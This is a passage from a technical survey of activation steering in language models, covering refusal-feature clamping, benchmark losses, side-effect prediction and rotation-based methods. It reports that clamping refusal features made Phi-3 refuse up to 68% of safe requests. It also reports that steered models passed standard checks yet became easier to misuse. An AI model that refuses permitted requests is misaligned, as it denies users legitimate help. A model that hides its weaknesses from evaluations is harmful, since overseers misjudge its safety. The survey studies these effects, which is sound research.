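where zᵢ is the feature's natural strength and dᵢ its direction. Clamping is thus additive steering with a strength that varies by token. On a maths question where a refusal feature is inactive, zᵢ is zero and the activation receives the full shift, c times dᵢ.

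In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of the model's sixth layer. To find features linked to refusal, they collected the features that were active while the model refused one harmful request, then clamped them and counted refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. They tried a range of strengths for the most effective feature and chose two for the main tests.

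| Test | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model's accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the drop. The model picked option C far more often than any other.

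As a control, they amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases more than amplifying the refusal feature did. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage was therefore not specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues did not test random directions of the same length, so the control does not show whether the feature directions or the size of the shift caused the damage.

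The losses also appeared in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

Instructing the model to consider safety before responding protected it about as well as clamping the feature, and preserved more of its capability. O'Brien and colleagues measured how often harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation succeeded. The average success rate was 56% for the unsteered model, 33% with the feature clamped to 12, and 29% with the instruction. MMLU stayed at 68.0% with the instruction but was 36.0% with the clamp.

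Losses can differ greatly between features in the same layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the three features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They added each feature's direction at twice the highest strength it had reached on the reasoning text. They tested the steered model on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

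| Feature | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-point drop. Two of the steered GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering may have disrupted the form of the answers as well as the knowledge behind them. The AIME results are weaker evidence, because the test has so few problems that one or two answers can change the score by several points.

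The experiment used only one non-zero strength and scaled each feature by that feature's own maximum. The added vectors may therefore have had different lengths, so we can't tell how much of the gap between features 1053 and 578 comes from direction and how much from length. The features' names don't explain much either. Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few typical words, and inserting those words into unrelated text was enough to activate 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

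### Cases where little was lost

Additive steering can also leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) steered layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B to make its answers fit the customs of particular countries. The YaPO method learns a list of changes to sparse-autoencoder features by making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. They compared it with an ordinary difference of averages, a difference of averages computed on autoencoder features, and a vector learned directly in activation space.

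The unsteered model scored 57.6% on MMLU. With the Spanish and Arabic steering vectors, all four methods scored between 56.8% and 57.7%. Sparse features cannot explain why the scores changed so little, since the vector learned directly in activation space stayed slightly closer to the baseline than YaPO did.

The same methods did less well on other tests. When the model wrote free answers to the Portuguese questions, the ordinary difference of averages cut its mean score from 5.5 to 2.6 out of 10, while YaPO scored 5.6. The MMLU test used vectors made for multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how the free-answer vectors would affect MMLU scores. In a sweep of strengths on the cultural questions, both difference-of-averages methods often collapsed above 0.5, while YaPO did best at 1.5 or 2. But YaPO's training builds some of the strength into the vector itself, so multipliers aren't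 directly comparable across methods.

Several things differ between these experiments and the Phi-3 study, and no experiment varies them one at a time:

- **Strength.** Raising the clamp on Phi-3 from 10 to 12 cost a further 23 points on MMLU. Cho and colleagues kept features near their natural average, and MMLU stayed within a point of its baseline up to a strength of 1.5.
- **Layer.** O'Brien and colleagues steered the sixth layer because their autoencoder trained best there. Bounhar and colleagues chose layer 15 of 26 after testing which layer carried the cultural information.
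- **Feature.** Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with the same number of random ones in each layer. MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%, far below the rate for guessing. Ong and colleagues' random directions did almost nothing, but they kept to strengths at which the text remained fluent.
- **Test.** MMLU needs only one letter, while GSM8K needs many correct steps in a row, and a steering vector acts on every token of the working. When Cho and colleagues chose features specifically to improve GSM8K, the average score still fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs.

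### Why one benchmark is not enough

A stable MMLU score says little about abilities that MMLU does not test. *SteeringSafety* therefore measures side effects with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. It steers one of these at a time and measures the change in the others. Its summary figure, called entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

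over all the datasets outside the steered area. If four such scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 10 points, entanglement is 5 although the average change is 2.5, so a single large side effect counts heavily. Squaring also means that an accidental improvement counts as much as a loss.

In *SteeringSafety*, average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% across five steering methods and three models. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements shifted most. Steering models to contradict the prompt's text less often made Gemma 2 2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B's more right-leaning. Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes. The small effect on reasoning is partly due to the study's design, which screens candidate settings by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions,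 measured by KL divergence.

Dividing the wanted effect by entanglement gives a ratio for comparing methods. When the goal was to reduce bias, a difference-of-averages vector scored 4.14 on Llama 3.1 8B but −0.05 on Qwen2.5 7B, so a good result on one model is a poor guide to results on another. A mild intervention can also have a high ratio because its entanglement is very low, and even the successful attempts to reduce bias had effects below 20%.

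*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) separates three things that steering should preserve: general ability, measured with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K; behaviour closely related to the target; and that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial conditions. The paper tests five steering methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one case, models steered to stop refusing harmless requests largely passed the standard checks but became substantially easier to misuse.

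The same pattern appeared in a second task, which was to make models follow information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering achieved this, and the models kept their fluency, benchmark scores and ability to answer from memory when the prompt gave no information. But irrelevant or misleading text in the prompt now misled them more often. This could not have been detected with a test set containing only reliable information, so the checks need to include cases where the new behaviour would be a mistake.

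### Steering that fails without geometric damage

When a sweep finds no strength that works, the vector may have pushed activations somewhere harmful, or the model may not use that direction to choose its answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If the model does not yet represent the concept at the steered layer, no method can work there. If it represents the concept in a form that does not line up with its output, adding a difference of averages fails. If the concept does line up with the output, adding that difference works.

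Billa studied this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to find the most probable next token. The share of prompts for which that token is correct measures how directly later computation can use the concept at that layer. Applying the same matrix to the steering vector shows which tokens the vector favours. For odd and even numbers, the vector separated the two groups of examples, but "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens it favoured, and adding the vector raised that word's probability by only 0.003.

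The choice of layer can cause the same problem. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" instead of "London". Steering at layer 13, in the middle of the network, had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model say that Big Ben is in Paris. In a related test, a trained classifier could identify the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect.

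The right direction can also vary between prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites an earlier finding that difference-of-averages vectors push behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Successes and reversals can cancel out in an average over prompts, so a sweep should also record the share of prompts on which behaviour moves the wrong way. Braun found that steering is more likely to succeed when the differences between paired training examples point in a consistent direction. Variation in the size of those differences mattered much less.

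Steering can also fail because it cannot supply what the behaviour needs. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper suggests that a steering vector can strengthen a general tendency but struggles to add detailed knowledge that is not already active. In any of these cases, raising the strength is likely to add side effects without producing the wanted behaviour.

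### Predicting side effects before steering

A full sweep requires running every test at every strength for every candidate vector, so several researchers have looked for ways to predict, with less compute, which vectors will do the least harm.

Billa's measure comes from running the unsteered model once on each prompt. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in five models, concepts that scored higher on the logit lens also responded more strongly to steering (rank correlation 0.86–0.91). Some of this correlation is trivial, because concepts scoring near zero hardly respond. Without those concepts, the correlation was still 0.84–0.93 on three models but only about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B.

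To include side effects, Billa divided the gain in the target word's probability by the KL divergence that steering caused on 50 unrelated prompts. This efficiency measure correlated with the logit-lens score at 0.63–0.65 in three models. A high value can come from a large gain or a small side effect, so the correlation doesn't show that steering concepts with high logit-lens scores disturbs the model less. All these tests also involved only a single next word, where it is clear what counts as a right answer.

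*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) forecasts side effects separately from the wanted effect. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation at the last token. He measured stability, which is how consistently the output probabilities move in the same direction across texts, and collateral, which is how many other features change noticeably in a later layer. Duan then tried to predict both with a simple regression on facts available before steering, such as how often the feature is active, how similar its direction is to those of other features, and how strongly it acts on the output directly.

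| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for collateral | Did features predicted to be clean do better on new texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Yes, on both |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | On stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | On collateral only, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | On collateral only |

For the last column, Duan compared 25–32 features predicted to steer cleanly with as many predicted to steer badly, and measured collateral relative to the size of the effect on the output. On Llama, the features predicted to steer cleanly caused 26% less collateral. The two groups changed the output by almost the same amount overall, so weaker steering doesn't explain the difference. This is some of the better evidence that the direction of a shift affects its side effects independently of its size.

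The best predictor of collateral depended on the model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, meaning how closely a feature's direction matches those of its nearest neighbours. In Llama and Pythia it was the strength of the feature's direct effect on the output, and in Pythia the geometric measures alone predicted collateral poorly. A predictor therefore has to be fitted separately for each model, which requires steering a few hundred features first.

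Most of Duan's tests used one small strength, and when Duan doubled it in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral (movement in other features) weakened. That movement may or may not lower a score on MMLU or GSM8K. Forecasts like these can help narrow down which vectors to test, but nobody has yet shown that they can predict the strength at which a model starts to lose its abilities.

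## Steering by rotation and limiting effects on other features

Adding a steering vector changes both an activation's angle to the concept direction and its norm. The steering strength controls both, so varying it can't show which change causes the damage. Take an activation h = (3, 4) and a concept direction d = (1, 0). We can add 5d to h, or we can rotate h until it makes the same angle with d as h + 5d does. The cosine of the angle with d is 1 when an activation points along d and 0 when it is perpendicular to d.

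| | Activation | Cosine with d | Norm | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| After adding 5d | (8, 4) | 0.894 | 8.94 | 5 |
| After rotating | (4.47, 2.24) | 0.894 | 5 | 2.30 |

Rotation moves the activation less than half as far as addition does. But it also shrinks the second coordinate, which represents everything in the activation apart from the concept. That coordinate falls from 4 to 2.24 under rotation and stays at 4 under addition.

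The effect of addition also depends on the activation. Adding 5d to (−3, 4) gives (2, 4), which has a smaller norm than before and a cosine of only 0.447. Adding it to (30, 40) raises the cosine from 0.6 to just 0.66. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the general rule for adding λd, where d has length 1:

new norm / old norm = √(1 + (2λ d·h + λ²) / ‖h‖²)

One fixed vector therefore steers some tokens much harder than others.

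### Rotating within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that developers should control the angle. One reason is RMSNorm, the normalisation step that Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 apply before every attention and feed-forward block. It divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned number, so a block receives the same input from (3, 4) as from (6, 8). The other reason is that norms grow from layer to layer, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too weak at another, while an angle has the same meaning at every layer.

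Their method rotates activations in one plane, which it uses at every layer. The plane's first axis, b₁, is the concept direction. To find it, Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of averages at each normalisation step and keep the one most similar to all the others. The second axis, b₂, comes from the direction along which these differences vary most, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, steering to an angle φ gives

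h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos φ b₁ + sin φ b₂)

The formula replaces p with a vector of the same length at the chosen angle. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which Vu and Nguyen expect to limit interference with other features. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point partly towards the concept.

Leaving most of the activation unchanged also limits how strongly the method can steer. Suppose that h = (3, 4, 12), with a norm of 13, that the plane contains the first two axes, and that the concept direction is the first axis. Rotating h to an angle of zero gives (5, 0, 12), whose cosine with the concept direction is 5/13, or about 0.38. This is the highest cosine that any rotation in this plane can give.

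Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10° intervals around the circle. They used tinyBenchmarks, which takes 100 questions from each of six standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. Accuracy mostly stayed near its unsteered level, except for Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores fell at angles between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models remained coherent.

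They also compared the fixed plane with the plane that contains h and d, in which adding d moves the activation. They measured fluency by the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text. In Gemma 2 9B, perplexity peaked at 2.3 with the fixed plane and at 35.1 with the plane through h and d, compared with 2.2 without steering. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the plane through h and d overlaps with unrelated features. The size of the shift may explain the result equally well. Rotating (3, 4, 12) to 180° in the fixed plane gives (−5, 0, 12), which moves the activation by 8.9. Rotating it to the same angle in the plane of h and d gives (−13, 0, 0), which moves it by 20.4 and removes every component except the concept's.

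### Moving along the sphere

All activations with the same norm lie on a sphere. Spherical interpolation, or slerp, moves an activation towards d along the shortest path on that sphere. Let ĥ be h divided by its norm, θ the angle between h and d, and t the fraction of that angle to cover. Then

h′ = ‖h‖ × [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) d] / sin θ

In the opening example, θ is 53.1°. Setting t to one half reduces the angle to 26.6° and gives (4.47, 2.24), the rotated activation in the table. The path depends only on h and d, unlike the paths that some methods fit to curved concepts.

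You et al. give much the same reason as Vu and Nguyen for keeping the norm: normalisation layers hold magnitudes steady while direction carries the meaning, and addition disturbs this by an uncontrolled amount. You et al. also use a gate that sets t separately for each token. If c is the cosine between the activation and d, the gate computes −tanh(κc), where κ controls how sharply it responds. When this value is below a threshold, t is zero and the activation doesn't change. Above the threshold, t grows as the activation points further away from the concept.

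They steered two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice column shows the average of three accuracy measures, and the written-answer column shows the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
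| Llama 3.1 8B | Slerp with gate | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Slerp with gate | 51.6 | 77.8 |

Slerp did best on both measures. Addition lowered the quality of written answers on Qwen but not on Llama, so changing the norm doesn't always reduce quality. Both columns come from the benchmark that the steering was meant to improve, so they provide little evidence about losses on other tasks. Ordinary addition has no gate, so these scores don't separate the benefit of the gate from that of rotation.

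### Separating the angle from the norm

Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva tested the assumptions behind both methods in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They write any activation as

h = r(c d + √(1 − c²) v)

where r is its norm, c is its cosine with the concept direction, and v is a vector of length 1 for everything else. In the opening example, r is 5, c is 0.6 and v is (0, 1). A steered activation then has two separate settings, the target cosine γ and the norm multiplier β:

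h′ = βr(γ d + √(1 − γ²) v)

Slerp to a chosen cosine is the case where β is 1. Addition can reach the same cosine if its strength varies by token:

λ = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For the opening example, this gives the expected strength of 5. This matched addition produces the same direction as slerp but can change the norm, so any difference between them must come from the norm.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering each one three-quarters of the way through its layers. The concepts came from four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each dataset, they computed a direction as the difference of averages from 256 pairs of examples and used it for every method.

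They first measured how much norms vary. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute Gemma's spread to the extra normalisation it applies after each block. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that norms cluster tightly in the four models it covers, and treats activations as points on one sphere. The single-sphere model evidently suits some architectures better than others. Slerp doesn't depend on it, because slerp keeps each token's own norm.

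Next, they trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the original activation, from its direction alone or from its norm alone. Removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Classifiers that saw only the norm scored 45–58%, close to guessing. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that these concepts are encoded mainly in the activation's direction. The norm-only result is the stronger evidence, because dividing by the norm removes only one of thousands of quantities and would rarely hurt a classifier much. The finding covers only three kinds of concept.

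### Why the norm still matters

Given how little information the norm carries about the concept, it might be safest to keep it constant. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva held the target cosine constant and varied only β. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the gain in the wanted behaviour, in percentage points, when β is 1.

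| Target cosine | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Gain at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity by almost half, and did so in all 70 cases tested. The desired behaviour changed little with β. Matched addition also had lower perplexity than slerp at high cosines, and usually higher MMLU accuracy. These results are strong evidence against always preserving the norm.

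The practical gain from adjusting β is smaller than it looks, because a model with 83 times the normal perplexity is still badly damaged. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the wanted behaviour by less than a point but multiplied perplexity by more than four, and raising it further weakened the wanted behaviour. At 0.3, where the trade-off is much better, the choice of norm hardly matters. A developer would gain far more from choosing a moderate angle than from adjusting β.

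Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm limits how much information it can hold, so forcing in a strong concept leaves less room for other information. But multiplying the whole activation by β enlarges the concept and everything else equally, and the next block's normalisation removes the increase. The norm can still matter because each later block adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, where a larger steered activation makes that output relatively smaller. The extra norm might therefore help by weakening the later layers' response to an unfamiliar direction, though the experiment doesn't test this.

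In other comparisons, however, restoring the norm after ordinary addition, which uses the same strength for every token, made little difference. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that both preserve the norm, and matched their average cosines. At high strengths, rotating every token by the same angle raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the norm. Perplexity therefore also depends on how a method distributes the rotation among tokens.

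### Giving some directions a higher cost

Slerp always takes the shortest path, which assumes that moves in all directions do equal harm. In a further experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva tested this assumption by starting from slerp's result and turning v by about 11° towards another direction, keeping the norm and the cosine with d the same. Perplexity rose by 15–21% when they turned it towards random directions and by 32–43% when they turned it towards directions in which activations vary most. For a given turn, all these directions leave the activation equally far from where it started, so the size of the move can't explain the difference. This is direct evidence that direction matters, although they tried only two directions of each kind.

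Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build such differences into a method called COAST. Let δ be the shift from the original activation to the steered one. If a vector f represents some other feature, the shift changes the activation's alignment with that feature by f·δ. Averaging the square of this change over all the other features gives the collateral cost:

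cost = δᵀΣδ

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ, a matrix that measures how strongly the features lie along each direction. Suppose Σ = diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shift (1, 0) then has a penalty of 9, while (0, 1) has a penalty of 1, although both have length 1.

COAST scales the activation to length 1 and looks for the cheapest steered activation that also has length 1 and has a chosen cosine α with d. In three dimensions the candidates form a circle around d, like a line of latitude around a pole. The search takes four steps:

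1. Start at the candidate x that slerp would choose.
2. Compute 2Σ(x − h), the direction in which the cost rises fastest.
3. Remove the parts of that direction that lie along x and d, so that a small step changes neither the norm nor the cosine.
4. Move the opposite way along the set of candidates, then repeat from step 2 or stop and restore the original norm.

For an invented example, let h = (0, 0.8, 0.6), d = (1, 0, 0), α = 0.8 and Σ = diag(1, 9, 1). A step size of 0.3, which Nguyen and colleagues use after scaling Σ so that its largest weight is 1, gives these results:

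| Choice | Steered activation | Length of shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slerp | (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) | 0.89 | 1.62 |
| COAST after one step | (0.8, 0.53, 0.27) | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Lowest possible cost | (0.8, 0.58, 0.14) | 0.95 | 1.27 |

COAST changes the second coordinate less than slerp does, because changes there do more harm, and it changes the third coordinate more. Its overall shift is slightly longer than slerp's but does less harm, even though a rule of making the smallest change would favor slerp.

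If Σ gives equal weight to every direction perpendicular to d, the candidate that minimises the objective is also the nearest, and COAST reduces to slerp. Slerp is also the best choice for limiting the worst change to any other feature when all that is known about those features is that they are perpendicular, or nearly perpendicular, to d. For other forms of Σ, Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised search with infinitely small steps reaches the objective's minimum. Their experiments use a single step, which guarantees only that the objective does not increase.

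### What COAST gains in practice

Nguyen and colleagues tested four models on tinyBenchmarks and averaged the results over the whole range of steering settings.

| Model | Average accuracy, slerp | Average accuracy, COAST | GSM8K, slerp | GSM8K, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 72.2% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
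| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4% | 71.4% | 61.7% | 62.0% |

COAST and slerp differed by no more than about 0.3 points in average accuracy and had nearly the same perplexity. COAST did better on GSM8K in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but slerp did slightly better on TruthfulQA in three of them. Each test had only 100 questions, so these differences are weak evidence that the cost matrix protects capability.

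COAST has little to improve because of how the experiments set α. For each token, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the chosen setting, which lies between −1 and 1, by the size of the activation's existing cosine with d. Steering can therefore weaken or reverse that alignment but never strengthen it, so tokens that have little to do with the concept barely move. For example, if an activation of length 1 starts with a cosine of 0.1, slerp can shift it by at most 0.2.

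This rule also affects the comparison with addition, which doesn't use it. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST's accuracy is up to 20% higher than addition's when both produce the wanted effect equally strongly. Since slerp preserves accuracy almost as well without a cost matrix, most of that advantage probably comes from the smaller shifts or the constant norm.

As further evidence for the cost formula, they report that higher collateral cost went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the data come from addition and COAST at many strengths, and a stronger intervention generally has a higher cost under any reasonable Σ, so plain distance might predict accuracy equally well. A fairer test would compare shifts of equal length but different cost. Aparin and Gaintseva come close to this with their 11° turns.

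### Estimating the cost matrix

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Σ has to be estimated from something measurable. One option is to take the feature directions from a sparse autoencoder and weight each by how strongly it is active on ordinary text. This requires an autoencoder for every layer and ignores which features tend to be active together. Nguyen and colleagues instead scale every activation h to length 1 and average hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they steer. This average accounts for features that are active together and doesn't require a list of features.

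The substitution assumes that the directions in which activations are usually large matter most. The 11° turns support this assumption, but Salfati's finding that GPT-2 also depends on its low-variance directions is evidence against it. A cost matrix built from activations would barely penalize changes in those directions. The mean activation is also not subtracted before the matrix is built, so when activations sit in a narrow cone, the matrix can give the cone's axis a very large weight.

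Rare abilities have a similar problem. A feature that reaches a strength of 10 on one token in a thousand adds 0.1 to the average square, while a feature with a strength of 1 on every token adds 1. For example, if the rare feature matters for computer code, a matrix from general web text will barely protect it. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers can choose text to match the abilities they want to keep. The choice of text is therefore part of the method, and it is especially important to test abilities that the text doesn't cover.

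### When the extra steps are worth it

For weak steering, addition is usually enough. If an activation starts perpendicular to d, adding enough of d to bring their cosine to 0.3 raises the activation's norm by 5%, compared with 40% for a cosine of 0.7. The main risk at low strengths is that the added vector is too large for tokens with small norms. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reduces this risk by making the strength proportional to each token's norm. It uses covariance at an earlier stage than COAST does, to select which directions the steering vector may contain.

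Setting a target cosine makes more sense when norms vary widely or when a developer steers many layers. It needs only a few extra operations per token. Slerp and matched addition both reach the target exactly, but judging by the results above, letting the norm grow is better when the target is high. Angular Steering's fixed plane suits cases where limiting the disturbance matters more than strong alignment. A gate that skips irrelevant tokens works with any of these methods and may protect more capability than the choice of method does.

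COAST is harder to justify as a default, mainly because developers have to measure and store its matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering at 64 places with full matrices requires storing about 1.1 billion numbers, compared with about 262,000 for the directions alone. The effect on speed is small, since COAST generates text 0.9–4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model and at most about 1.5% more slowly than slerp. COAST could be worthwhile if a developer has text that represents the abilities at risk and finds, in a strength sweep on separate tests, that it beats slerp at the same level of the wanted effect.

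Setting the cosine with the steering direction exactly doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on every prompt. In experiments on 100 concepts, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* found that results vary even when the steering direction is well aligned. It attributes this to the rest of the activation, parts of which can help or suppress the concept in ways that the difference between examples does not show. COAST changes that same part of the activation to limit effects on other features, so the activation it chooses may also change how well the steering works.

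## Steering along curved representations

Addition, rotation and COAST all steer towards a single direction. The values of some concepts lie along a curve, as the days of the week do in Llama 3.1 8B. For these concepts, the route from one value to another also matters.

Suppose the seven days sit at equal intervals around a circle with a radius of 1. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 (cos 77°) from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 from that midpoint, almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). An activation there therefore doesn't clearly represent any day. The path along the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

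Halfway along the circle, the activation is 1.25 from Monday, compared with 0.97 halfway along the straight line. Curved paths are therefore a useful test of the simpler explanation for capability loss, that larger shifts do more damage. If following the curve does less damage despite moving activations further, the size of the shift can't explain the difference.

Slerp would follow this circle only if the circle were centred on the origin of activation space, which is unlikely in a model whose activations all lie in a narrow cone.

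### Following the weekday curve

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method manifold steering. For weekdays, they gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", covering every day and every number from one to seven. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32, and fitted the weekday loop through the seven days' averages, within the 64 directions of greatest variance. Every position on this curve has a coordinate u, which for weekdays is an angle. Steering then takes two steps:

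1. To go part of the way from u₀ to u₁, choose a fraction t, compute u = (1 − t)u₀ + tu₁ and find the point on the curve with that coordinate.
2. Take the activation for a new prompt, replace its values along the 64 directions with that point, leave the rest alone and run the remaining layers.

For comparison, they moved in a straight line between the two days' average activations. They took 50 steps along each path and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages from 10 to 100. Letters and ages don't wrap around, so their curves have two ends, and u is the value's known place in the order.

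This is a stronger intervention than adding a vector, because it overwrites the answer the prompt called for. With Wednesday's point in place, the model should answer "Wednesday" whatever day the question asked about.

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of the line, words unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more probable than any day.

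### The behaviour manifold

To score these paths, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time to the model's outputs. They recorded each output as eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other words combined. They averaged the outputs that shared a correct answer, took the square root of each probability and ran a curve through the seven results. This curve, the behaviour manifold, approximates the model's outputs without intervention. For days of the week it is also a loop, because when the answer is Friday, for example, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

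The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance between two outputs is zero when they are identical. In an invented example, the natural output gives Tuesday a probability of 0.9 and Wednesday 0.1. A steered output that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.01, while one that gives Tuesday 0.1 and unrelated words 0.9 is at a distance of 1.20. The energy of a path is the sum of the distances from its 50 outputs to the nearest points on the behaviour manifold, so lower energy means more natural outputs.

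| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve's energy was about 2.8 times lower on average. But manifold steering changed only the part of the activation within the 64 directions, while the straight-line version replaced all 4,096 numbers, including whatever else the activation held about the prompt. The straight-line version may therefore have made the larger change, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the path's shape from the effect of the change's size.

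"Natural" also has a narrow meaning here, because the behaviour manifold and the activation curve are both interpolated between days. If the weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, the model may never produce a smooth blend of Tuesday and Wednesday by itself.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances along the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave lower correlations, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Some of the agreement between the curves is built in for letters and ages, because both curves pass through the values in the same known order, so the distance along either one grows with every value.

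### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce the outputs along it. They started from a straight line and adjusted the activations within 32 of the 64 directions until the model's outputs matched the target at 20 points. They call the result a pullback path.

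If geometry and behaviour are linked, this path should bend towards the activation curve, even though the search doesn't use that curve. The table gives each path's R², which is 1 when every point of the path lies on the activation curve.

| Task | Pullback path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

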